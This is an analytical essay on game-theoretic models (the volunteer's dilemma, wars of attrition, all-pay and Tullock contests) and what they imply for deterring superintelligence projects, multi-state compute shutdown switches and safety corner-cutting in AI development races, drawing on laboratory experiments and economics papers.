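Suppose a would-be violator gains G if nobody punishes the violation and loses L if somebody does. If π is the probability that nobody punishes it, the violator expects to gain from the violation when πG > (1 − π)L, that is, when G > L(1 − π)/π. The figures below use c/b = 0.2.

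| Players able to punish | Chance that each abstains | Chance that all abstain | Gain above which violation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | No gain is enough |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 24 times the loss |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 10.2 times |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 6.5 times |
| 20 | 92% | 18% | 4.4 times |
| Unlimited | Near 100% | 20% | 4 times |

A group of any size deters a violator that would gain less than four times what it stands to lose. A violator that would gain eight times what it stands to lose is deterred when two or three players could punish it, but not when four could.

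The cost of punishing matters more than the number of potential punishers. If c is half of b, two potential punishers fail to deter when the gain is three times the loss, and five fail when it is 1.4 times the loss. If c is a twentieth of b, any gain of less than 19 times the loss is deterred, however many potential punishers there are.

An extra defender can also stop a threat from deterring entry in the entry game introduced at the start. With two defenders, fighting reduces the fighter's payoff by 0.5 and spares each defender a loss of 1, so c/b is 0.5 and both hold back 25 per cent of the time. The challenger gets 1 by staying out and 0 if it enters and anyone fights. Suppose it gets 3 by entering unopposed. Against two defenders, entering is worth 0.75 on average, so the challenger stays out. With three defenders, the chance that all of them hold back rises to 35 per cent, so entering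 is worth 1.06 on average and the challenger enters.

### When one player is known to be stronger

The players so far are identical, but real defenders seldom are. If their costs or benefits differ, the equilibrium in which everyone randomises oddly has players with a higher ratio of cost to benefit acting more often. This is because a player is indifferent only if the probability that all the others abstain equals that player's own ratio. Suppose a strong player has a ratio of 0.5 and a weak one has 0.7. The strong player must abstain 70 per cent of the time to keep the weak one indifferent, and the weak player must abstain 50 per cent of the time to keep the strong one indifferent. So the strong player acts 30 per cent of the time and the weak one 50 per cent.

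People are unlikely to behave like that. In another equilibrium, the strong player always acts and everybody else abstains. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection selects this one, and the size of the group then makes no difference. If the violator knows who will act, it doesn't commit the violation, so being the known enforcer is little burden as long as the threat works.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested this with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to recover the money for all of them. The price was 25 units for whichever victim paid in some groups, while in others it was 25 for one particular victim and 35 for any of the rest. The computer reshuffled groups and roles after every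 round.

With equal costs, each victim acted 47 per cent of the time in groups of two and 24 per cent in groups of five, compared with equilibrium predictions of 50 and 16 per cent. The equilibrium also predicts that the chance of at least one victim acting will fall from 75 per cent in groups of two to 58 per cent in groups of five. The experiment found no significant fall, because victims in groups of five acted more often than predicted.

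When costs were unequal, the weak victims almost never acted, while the strong victim acted 88 per cent of the time in groups of two and 73 per cent in groups of five. In the last five of the 15 rounds, the rates were 90 and 84 per cent, so players in the larger groups seem to have needed time to see who was expected to act. Przepiorka and Diekmann looked for this learning only after seeing the main results, and say it needs confirming.

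In another 15 rounds, a thief also paid a fine of 60 units if anyone punished them. If equal victims play the mixed equilibrium, a thief loses 20 units on average by stealing from two of them and gains 70 by stealing from five. The fine did reduce theft more in the smaller groups, but some of the difference between group sizes must come from the loot, because a thief could take 250 units from five victims and only 100 from two. Among groups of five, thieves stole less when one victim was strong.

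Diekmann and Przepiorka's *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015) reports experiments in which groups relied on their strongest member to punish, even when punishing cost that member more than it recovered.

### Do larger groups fail more often?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. *Let George Do It* presents this argument alongside Diekmann's model. The model's equilibrium is consistent with Olson's argument, but the experimental results mostly are not.

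Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, asked 203 people in groups of 2 to 101 to decide once whether to volunteer. The benefit was 100 and the cost of volunteering was 50. Holt (2005), in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, reports the observed rates of volunteering, which appear here beside the equilibrium's predictions.

| Group size | Each acts: observed | Each acts: predicted | Nobody acts: observed | Nobody acts: predicted |
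|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 0% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 1% | 0% | 50% |

People acted less often in larger groups, but the rate levelled off between a fifth and a third. The reported rates at which nobody acted match what the individual rates imply if people choose independently, so they appear to be calculated rather than counted from real groups. Kopányi-Peuker writes that Franzen paid the participants after assigning them to groups, while *Let George Do It* describes the payments as hypothetical.

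In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had paid participants play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Volunteering cost a player 0.2, and every player gained 0.8 if anyone in the group volunteered. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 6 per cent in groups of 2 to 22 per cent in groups of 12. Participants did volunteer less often in larger groups, as predicted, but it became rarer for nobody to volunteer.

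Their explanation is that people choose with some noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, players take the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. If acting is worth d more than abstaining, a player acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λd)),

where λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they approach the ordinary equilibrium. Everyone's expectations must still be right, so d itself depends on how often the others act. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* fits the model to the same data and, like Goeree and colleagues, finds a λ of about 11. The fitted model compares with the ordinary equilibrium as follows.

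| Group size | Each acts: equilibrium | Each acts: with noise | Nobody acts: equilibrium | Nobody acts: with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Noise pulls every rate towards one half, so in a large group more people act than the equilibrium predicts. Acting is worse than abstaining by at most its cost of 0.2, so with this λ each player acts at least 10 per cent of the time, however large the group becomes. In a large enough group, somebody will therefore almost certainly act.

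In pairs, though, the same noise makes failure more likely. Holt ran a classroom game with c/b at 0.2, where in equilibrium each member of a pair acts 80 per cent of the time. The students acted about 60 per cent of the time, which implies that nobody acts in 16 per cent of pairs instead of 4 per cent. In groups of four, they acted about 40 per cent of the time, very close to the prediction. Franzen's pairs acted more often than the equilibrium predicts, so this isn't a general rule about pairs, but small groups can't rely on noise to make failure less likely.

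Random error may not fully explain people's behavior either. Goeree and colleagues found that participants differed more than the simple model allows, as if some people enjoy volunteering. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) suggests that some players dislike not knowing the odds that others will act. In that model, larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, and a large enough group is certain to get the benefit.

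In Kopányi-Peuker's own experiment, 648 people each made a single decision, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of volunteering of 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three, nobody volunteered in 33 per cent of groups when the cost was low and 59 per cent when it was high, compared with 35 and 72 per cent in equilibrium. All 16 of the larger groups, which had 15, 39 or about 100 members, got at least one volunteer, although in equilibrium about half of the low-cost groups and nearly four-fifths of the high-cost ones would have had none. Only two groups had 39 members and two had about 100, so the evidence that the largest groups succeed comes mainly from the individual rates of volunteering, which stayed near a fifth.

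### Sabotage when several states could act

If several states want to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, one successful attack benefits them all. The benefit b is the loss a state avoids when the project stops. The cost c includes the attack and any retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument implies that more rivals mean more deterrence, but only if each rival's readiness to attack is fixed. In the equilibrium, each rival is less likely to attack when there are more potential attackers. With c/b at 0.2, the chance that at least one state attacks is 96 per cent with two states, 87 per cent with five and 83 per cent with ten.

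Even an 87 per cent chance of attack may not deter the leader. A state that expects to dominate all its rivals could well value success at more than 6.5 times its loss from a ruined data centre. It would then go ahead with the project, and the threat would lead to attacks instead of preventing them. Sabotage might still stop the project, but if each attempt works only half the time, the effective ratio of cost to benefit doubles to 0.4, and with five states the project survives 32 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent.

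The success of large groups in the laboratory is not very reassuring here, because few states could sabotage a well-defended project. Those groups also had far too many volunteers. In Kopányi-Peuker's low-cost group of about 100, more than 20 people paid for something that one could have provided. The extra volunteers only wasted some money in the experiment, but if three states secretly attacked the same data centre in the same week, the target might take it for a coordinated act of war.

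A known enforcer would avoid both problems. Delaney's argument gives China that role, and if everyone agreed, the number of other hostile states would hardly matter. But the players in Zurich could read one another's costs on a screen and had 15 rounds to get used to them. States hide their capacity for sabotage and may get no practice. China might leave the job to Russia because Russia has less to lose in AI, while Russia leaves it to China because China has better hackers. A single enforcer also gives the leader only one state to buy off or disable. (If states can watch and wait, each may also delay its attack, and if they expect further disputes, a reputation for punishing may be worth its cost.)

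### Giving many states a switch

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence extends the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It is meant to solve the problem of who carries out a threat by giving that job to an international organisation. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few monitored sites and develop advanced AI there. It would punish violations by withdrawing access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

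States would keep their own means of enforcement in case the organisation failed or was captured. A minority of members, for example 30 per cent, could switch off computing facilities remotely. This low threshold is meant to stop any coalition from protecting a dangerous project by colluding or failing to intervene, without letting a handful of states abuse the switch. In extreme cases, a single state could attack a facility with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities to limit the harm.

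In the volunteer's dilemma, the switch helps mainly by reducing what a member loses by acting. Suppose any one of ten members can use it, and let c/b be the ratio of that loss to the benefit each member gets if someone acts. If c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the chance that nobody acts falls from 17 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With a 30 per cent threshold, three of the ten must vote for a shutdown. In the equilibrium where members randomise and vote most often, the chance of too few votes is 23 per cent when c/b is 0.2 and about 1 per cent when it is 0.02. The threshold therefore does little harm when c/b is low, though it adds another equilibrium in which nobody votes.

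Pressing the button does a state no harm in itself, but a small state that votes to shut down a superpower's project may lose trade or security as a result. A secret ballot would reduce that loss, as would an alliance that shares it. If the states that act split the cost equally and c/b is 0.2, the chance that nobody acts falls from 4 to 1 per cent with two states and from 13 to 4 per cent with five. It stays below about 7 per cent with any number of states.

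The missile option requires only one state to act, but that state would face much worse consequences. This brings back the volunteer's dilemma in a severe form, because each state again has a strong reason to leave the action to another. The option would matter most if a state kept chips on its own territory and disabled their switches, which is also when retaliation would be most likely.

Somebody also has to found the organisation. Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union would form a coalition, announce in advance what kinds of AI development might provoke them, and press the United States and China to join. Other middle powers would benefit from that pressure without facing either superpower's anger, so they have an incentive to let the Europeans go first. According to the proposal, France probably won't start before AI systems are doing much of AI research themselves,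 and it is unclear whether the approach would do more good than harm.

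## Wars of attrition with many players

In the volunteer's dilemma, each player decides once, without seeing what the others do. States and companies can usually wait to see whether others act, so a volunteer may eventually come forward, but only after a damaging delay. The war of attrition models that delay. Every player incurs losses for as long as the contest lasts, and it ends when enough of them give up.

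Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, used the war of attrition to explain how animals settle disputes by display, without fighting. Two animals want a territory worth v to each, and every unit of time spent displaying lowers each animal's payoff by 1. If one retreats at time m, it gets −m and the other gets v − m.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal retreated after the same time, one that stayed slightly longer would always win. If that time were long enough to use up the value of the prize, v, an animal that retreated at once would do better. The stable strategy is to retreat at random, at a constant rate of 1/v per unit of time. Waiting then uses up the prize's whole value on average, so the expected gain from competing is zero.

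The model predicts that contests will vary greatly in length and that animals won't reveal how long they mean to continue, since an opponent who knew could outlast them. Maynard Smith cites a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish that fits both predictions fairly well. In that study, the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

With more than two players, it matters how many must give up before the contest ends. Sometimes one is enough, as when one flatmate cleans the shared toilet for everybody. In other contests all but a few must give up, as when a market has too many firms and they all lose money until most have closed.

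### When one player must give in

Suppose each of n players loses w per month until somebody gives in, and giving in costs c. If the players are alike, each gives in at the same rate λ per month. Waiting a short time dt costs a player w·dt. It saves the player c if one of the others gives in meanwhile, which happens with probability (n − 1)λ·dt. The player is indifferent when these are equal, so

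λ = w / ((n − 1)c).

Since any of the n players can end the contest, it ends at rate nλ, and the expected delay is

(n − 1)c / (nw).

If giving in costs as much as 12 months of waiting, the expected delay is 6 months with two players, 8 with three and 9.6 with five, and it approaches 12 months as the group grows. A player is willing to keep waiting only if the others together give in at rate w/c, the monthly cost of waiting divided by the cost of giving in, however many they are. The player's own rate adds to this but shrinks as the group grows, so the expected delay lengthens. The chance that the contest lasts more than a year rises from 14 per cent with two players to 29 per cent with five.

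Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, derives a more general formula that allows the players to differ. In both versions, players do no better on average than if they had given in at once. Five identical players together lose 5c on average, although one of them could have ended the contest at the start by giving in, with a loss of c.

These players know one another's costs, whereas those in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) know only their own. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) summarises Bliss and Nalebuff's result: players with higher costs wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost acts first. That player therefore does the job, though the others have to wait until then.

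Private costs also change the effect of group size. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin 2004), a set of lecture notes, implies that the formula above still gives the expected delay if c is replaced by the expected value of the lowest cost in the group. The table shows this delay in months for costs that average 12 months of waiting but vary by different amounts.

| Players | Everyone's cost is 12 | Private costs from 6 to 18 | Private costs from 0 to 24 |
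|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

A larger group is more likely to contain somebody who loses little by acting. If some players might lose almost nothing, this effect eventually outweighs everyone's greater temptation to wait as the group grows, and the delay disappears. If every possible player would lose a substantial amount, the delay never falls below a certain level, however large the group is.

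*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) extends this to players who differ in ways the others can see. In a large group with equal costs, the delay depends only on the highest value that any player might place on the outcome. If that value is four times the cost of acting, waiting destroys a quarter of the benefit.

Li also finds that a player has to act sooner if the others believe it cares more. They expect it to act, so they wait longer, which gives it less reason to wait. As a possible example, Li gives China's response to the killing of 13 crew members on two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong in October 2011. Thailand, Laos and Myanmar had long put up with drug trafficking in the region, but after the attack China took the lead in organising joint patrols. The model fits this case, but a simpler explanation also fits: China was the strongest state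 in the area and now had a grievance.

### When all but a few must give up

Bulow and Klemperer (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, analysed N + K firms competing for N prizes, so K firms must give up. Each firm knows how much it values a prize, but not how much the others do. The result depends on whether a firm that gives up stops paying the costs of competing.

If N + K firms compete for N prizes and a firm that closes makes no further losses, the K − 1 firms that value a prize least leave at once. The remaining N + 1 compete for the N prizes. For example, if fourteen firms compete in a market with room for three, ten leave immediately and four keep competing.

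Klemperer (2000) explains this in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory* using the revenue equivalence theorem. The theorem applies when players draw their values independently from the same range, the prizes always go to those who value them most, and a player with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. Players then spend the same amount on average under any set of rules. In a war of attrition over one prize, they therefore spend as much in total, on average, as they would in an ordinary rising auction. The winner of that auction pays the second-highest value, because the price stops rising when the last rival drops out.

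When only two firms are left, the same theorem implies that the rest of the war will cost them, on average, the lower of their two values. This is the second-highest value in the original group, which is also the average cost of the whole war. The firms must therefore have spent nothing before then, so all the others must have left immediately.

A single firm's decision leads to the same answer. Suppose two more firms must leave before the contest ends, and one of the remaining firms plans to leave tomorrow. Staying until then costs it a day's spending, and it wins only if two rivals leave within the day. With a tenth of a day left, the cost of staying would be a tenth as large, but the chance of two exits would be only about a hundredth as large. Any such firm close enough to its planned exit therefore does better to leave early, so it would not keep to its plan. When only one more exit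 is needed, the chance of winning shrinks no faster than the cost, and waiting can be worthwhile.

The result can't literally hold, because firms that know only their own values can't instantly learn which of them have the lowest. Klemperer treats it as a limit. If firms keep paying a small part of the cost after leaving, the early exits take a little time, and this time shrinks to zero as the post-exit cost does.

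At the other extreme, a firm that gives up keeps paying the same costs until the contest ends. In a battle over technical standards, for example, every firm loses business until the industry settles on one standard, even firms that have abandoned their own. Bulow and Klemperer found that in this case each firm's exit time does not depend on K or on what the other firms do.

Levin explains why. Shortly before its planned exit, a firm with a low value is sure to lose. It will pay the same whether it stays or leaves, so it cares only about ending the contest sooner, and it would leave early if that helped. It will wait until its planned exit only if leaving early makes no difference, which is true if all the others keep to fixed exit times. Once one more exit will end the contest, the same balance of costs and chances as before determines the firms' exit times. Since their plans don't change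 as rivals leave, they must have followed those times from the start.

Suppose firms' values for a single prize are spread evenly between 0 and 24 months of costs. A firm with a value of 12 leaves after 4.6 months, whether it began with one rival or thirteen. The contest still lasts longer with more firms, because it continues until the firm with the second-highest value leaves.

Many contests lie between these extremes. The next table adapts Levin's example of three firms competing for one prize, with the same spread of values.

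| Cost after leaving | First exit | End of the contest | Total cost to the three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 6 months | 12 months of one firm's costs |
| Half | 1 month | 7 months | 18 months |
| All | 2 months | 8 months | 24 months |

The more a firm still has to pay after leaving, the longer the weakest one stays and the more the contest costs everyone.

### Whether leaving an AI race ends the costs

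A developer that stops building frontier AI saves what it was spending on chips and researchers. If that spending were the only cost of competing, and the market could support N developers, all but N + 1 should leave almost immediately. In fact, new ones keep arriving. One likely reason is that nobody knows how many developers the market can support. Another is that a developer a few months behind the leaders can still earn money, so there are more prizes, and they are less equal, than the model assumes.

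Leaving also doesn't protect a developer from a disaster that another developer causes, so the race seems to belong in the middle row of the table, where part of the cost continues after a firm leaves. Suppose the danger costs each of the three firms as much per month as its spending does. The weakest firm then leaves after half a month, instead of at once as it would without the danger, because leaving no longer ends all of its costs. The contest ends after 3.5 months instead of 6, because staying costs twice as much, but the firms together lose 50% more.

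That calculation assumes that the danger ends when the contest does. This is plausible if competition creates the danger, so that the surviving developer can be more careful. If the survivor would be just as dangerous, the firms remain exposed whatever happens, and the danger does not affect when they leave. Their decisions then depend only on spending, and the model again predicts that most of them will leave immediately.

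The danger might also fall a little with each exit. A developer that left would then make everyone somewhat safer, including itself, and neither version of Bulow and Klemperer's model includes this reason to leave. If one developer's pause were enough to remove the danger, the race would be the contest in which only one player has to give in, and each firm would wait for another to stop.

### Who gives in

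The delays worked out above come from equilibria in which similar players behave alike, but other equilibria have no delay. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that when one player's surrender is enough to end the war and costs are known, each player has an equilibrium in which they give in at once. They gain nothing by waiting because the others never give in. These equilibria are all subgame perfect, so the usual test for empty threats doesn't rule any of them out.

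Wang shows that there are also equilibria in between, in which any one player gives in at the start with any probability p. If nobody gives in then, everyone plays as in the original calculation. With five players and a cost of 12 months, the expected delay is 9.6(1 − p) months, which can be anything from zero to 9.6 months.

If the players differ, the stronger ones tend to give in sooner in the equilibrium where they all randomise. Wang gives the example of three firms in a market with room for two. From most to least efficient, they lose 3, 4 and 5 per month during the contest, and would earn 25, 24 and 23 per month if they survived it. The most efficient firm has a 52 per cent chance of being the one to leave, and the least efficient has a 14 per cent chance. The least efficient firm finds waiting expensive, so it stays only if its rivals are likely to leave soon. If one firm is too much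 weaker than the others, this equilibrium doesn't exist.

Private information doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found a continuum of equilibria between two groups that differ in some visible way, such as age. One group can be aggressive and the other passive even if the difference doesn't affect what either stands to gain. Maynard Smith had already shown that such a difference can settle a contest immediately. In one experiment with hamadryas baboons, a male who arrived second left a female to the male already with her. When the experimenters reversed the order of arrival with another female, the same two males switched roles.

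A small doubt about whether a player will ever give in can make the prediction much more precise. Suppose two players have the same waiting costs, but one values winning twice as much as the other. If both are certain to give in eventually, the stronger player loses two times out of three in the equilibrium where they randomise. Now suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that never gives in. By Levin's formula, there is then only one equilibrium, and the weaker player gives in at once 90 per cent of the time. Li proves that the equilibrium is also essentially unique with many players if each might value the outcome too little ever to act. At most one player can then have a positive chance of acting at the start, and some of the others may be certain to wait for a while.

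A deadline also selects a single outcome. Bilodeau and Slivinski assume that each player benefits from the job only until some final date. Close to that date the job is no longer worth doing, and the last player for whom it is still worthwhile can't expect anyone else to do it. Reasoning backwards, that player does it immediately. Other things equal, this is the player who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is the most impatient, or has the longest future. The argument requires all players to know each other's costs and final dates, and to trust each other to reason backwards too. AI developers know much less than that about one another, so they may wait a long time even if one of them has an obvious reason to go first.

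## Whether another competitor makes a race more dangerous

Players in a war of attrition choose how long to hold out while their losses grow. In many races, players instead choose how much to spend or how fast to go, and those who do more are more likely to win. Economists call this a contest, or an all-pay contest if the losers can't recover what they put in. When speed is dangerous, the effect of another competitor on the danger depends on how everyone's effort changes, and the standard models give different results for that change.

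### Two rules for winning

In an all-pay auction, the player who makes the greatest effort wins a prize worth V, and no player recovers its effort. As in the war of attrition, the players randomise. In the only equilibrium where all n identical players use the same strategy, each player's effort is at most x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). An effort of x then beats all n − 1 rivals with probability x/V, so the expected winnings equal the effort. The players' total effort averages V, however many players there are. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out the full set of equilibria in 1996. In some of them a few players stay out, but total effort still averages V.

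Chance plays a larger part in a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. (Economists call any such rule for turning efforts into chances a contest success function.) If the others' efforts add up to Y, a player with effort x gains VY/(x + Y)² in expected winnings for each small extra unit. It stops when that equals 1, the cost of the unit. With n identical players, Y is (n − 1)x, so each player's effort is

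x = (n − 1)V/n²,

and total effort is (n − 1)V/n. The table sets V at 100.

| Players | All-pay auction: each | All-pay auction: total | All-pay auction: highest | Tullock: each | Tullock: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 67 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 | 60 | 22 | 67 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 56 | 16 | 80 |
| 14 | 7 | 100 | 52 | 7 | 93 |

In both the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction, each player exerts less effort as the number of players grows. If danger depends on total effort, another competitor makes the Tullock contest more dangerous and doesn't change the danger of the all-pay auction. If danger depends on the highest individual effort, another competitor makes both contests safer.

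### Who bothers to enter

The two rules also differ in whether a weak competitor takes part. Suppose two players have the same costs and a third has higher ones. In an all-pay auction, even a slight disadvantage keeps the third player out, because the other two's expected costs already add up to the value of the prize. In a Tullock contest, the third joins unless its costs are at least twice theirs.

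Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, study entry into a race for AGI. Investing more than the others doesn't guarantee success in their model, and the race may have no winner at all. A team that invests x while its rival invests y succeeds with probability

ax/(b + x + y).

Here a is the best chance of success that the team's knowledge allows, and b is larger when the research is harder. Success is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c. Teams maximise their chance of success, provided they don't expect to lose money. A team can therefore keep investing until the two teams' total reaches a/c − b. The team with the higher limit invests up to it, so its rival can't invest anything without expecting a loss.

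Suppose a is 0.8 for the leader and 0.7 for the laggard, b is 0.1 and c is 1. The limits are then 0.7 for the leader and 0.6 for the laggard, so the leader invests 0.7 and the laggard stays out. The result changes if teams want profit.

| What the teams maximise | Leader invests | Laggard invests |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the chance of success | 0.70 | 0 |
| The leader maximises profit, the laggard its chance of success | 0.09 | 0.51 |
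| Both maximise profit | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Naudé and Dimitri infer that the number of teams racing for AGI will probably never be very large, which they consider good for safety. The first row supports that inference only because the leader spends all the profit it could have expected. A leader that keeps some of the profit leaves room for others, and judging by the number of developers in the United States and China, there seems to be plenty.

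They also consider a smaller prize for partial success, such as an advanced AI system that falls short of AGI. Such a prize encourages teams to invest more, which improves their research but also makes AGI more likely. They still recommend that governments offer one through public procurement with safety conditions. They propose a tax on the winner that rises to 100 per cent for the least friendly AGI. This tax could discourage harmful products, but it wouldn't deter a team from risking a disaster so severe that nobody could collect the tax afterwards.

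Another competitor can also make firms wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or delay to learn from a rival's experience. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Contest models leave out the harm that a winner might do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this harm in an early model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

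Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that ability matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth se, because the AI has to be safe for the winner to gain anything. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n on average. The two effects balance when

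s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, but cutting corners still buys the same increase in its chance of winning. So adding a team lowers everyone's safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams choose lower safety levels than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team lowers its safety just enough to leave the second-strongest no reason to compete. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2.

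| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. With five teams, halving the enmity parameter e lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 44 per cent when each team knows its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects. A merger would also reduce the number of teams.

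More teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the risk with the same values rises from 10 to 22 per cent, because with five teams the strongest is more likely to have a close rival.

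The older model's finding that ignorance is safer than knowledge depends on its rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one slightly behind can still win. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut more corners. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very decisive, so the older model is not a good general argument for secrecy.

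### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety slows a team down but uses none of its resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

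They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain by achieving AGI. With more firms than that, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet the firms continue to race. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

A much simpler example reproduces both results. Each of n developers controls an equal part of the pool and puts a share z of that part into speed. Its chance of winning is proportional to z², and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability z. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −3 to everyone.

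If all the developers choose the same z, raising z slightly increases a developer's chance of winning at the rate 2(n − 1)/(n²z). A win taken from a rival is worth 1 − z, because the risk of disaster is z whoever wins. On the other side, the developer had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and each added unit of risk would then cost it 4, the lost prize plus the disaster. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

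z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Developers | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

Three is the critical number here. With four developers, each would rather that nobody built AGI than build it itself. But if one dropped out, it would still face the danger from the other three, and its expected loss would rise from 0.64 to 0.82. The danger that rivals create anyway doesn't affect the decision, much as the shared catastrophe cancels out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That paper also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

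This result can explain why the head of an AI company might warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and invest billions at the same time. A rule that binds every firm removes some of the pressure to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about public calls for regulation, though a company could also want rules to keep out newcomers.

A binding promise by one firm can also help. If one of the two developers in the example committed to spending 10 per cent on speed, the other would cut its share from 20 to about 13.5 per cent. The risk of disaster would fall to 12 per cent, and both would be better off. The Harris School of Public Policy reports the same effect in the full model, and finds that a cautious, publicly funded project has a similar benefit.

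In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of restricting everyone's computing power.

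### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Polborn, one of the same economists, had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) finds that a race becomes dangerous when a second competitor joins, but that further competitors make it safer.

In this model, a technology causes a disaster if anyone pushes it past a limit that no player knows. Polborn compares this to the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, when nobody could be sure how large an explosion was safe. Each of N players chooses how far to go, x, so the probability of disaster, F(x), depends only on the largest x. If there is no disaster, each player wins with probability proportional to x^α, where a higher α makes a small lead more decisive. Each player's payoff is π for winning, 0 for surviving without winning, and −1 if there is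 a disaster.

A player that holds back more than another can increase x without adding risk, which improves its chance of winning. In any equilibrium without randomising, all players therefore choose the same x, even if they value the prize differently. Maximum risk is always one equilibrium, because a player has no reason to hold back if everyone else takes the maximum risk. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium and argues that players can find it, because it is the only one that remains if they move one after another.

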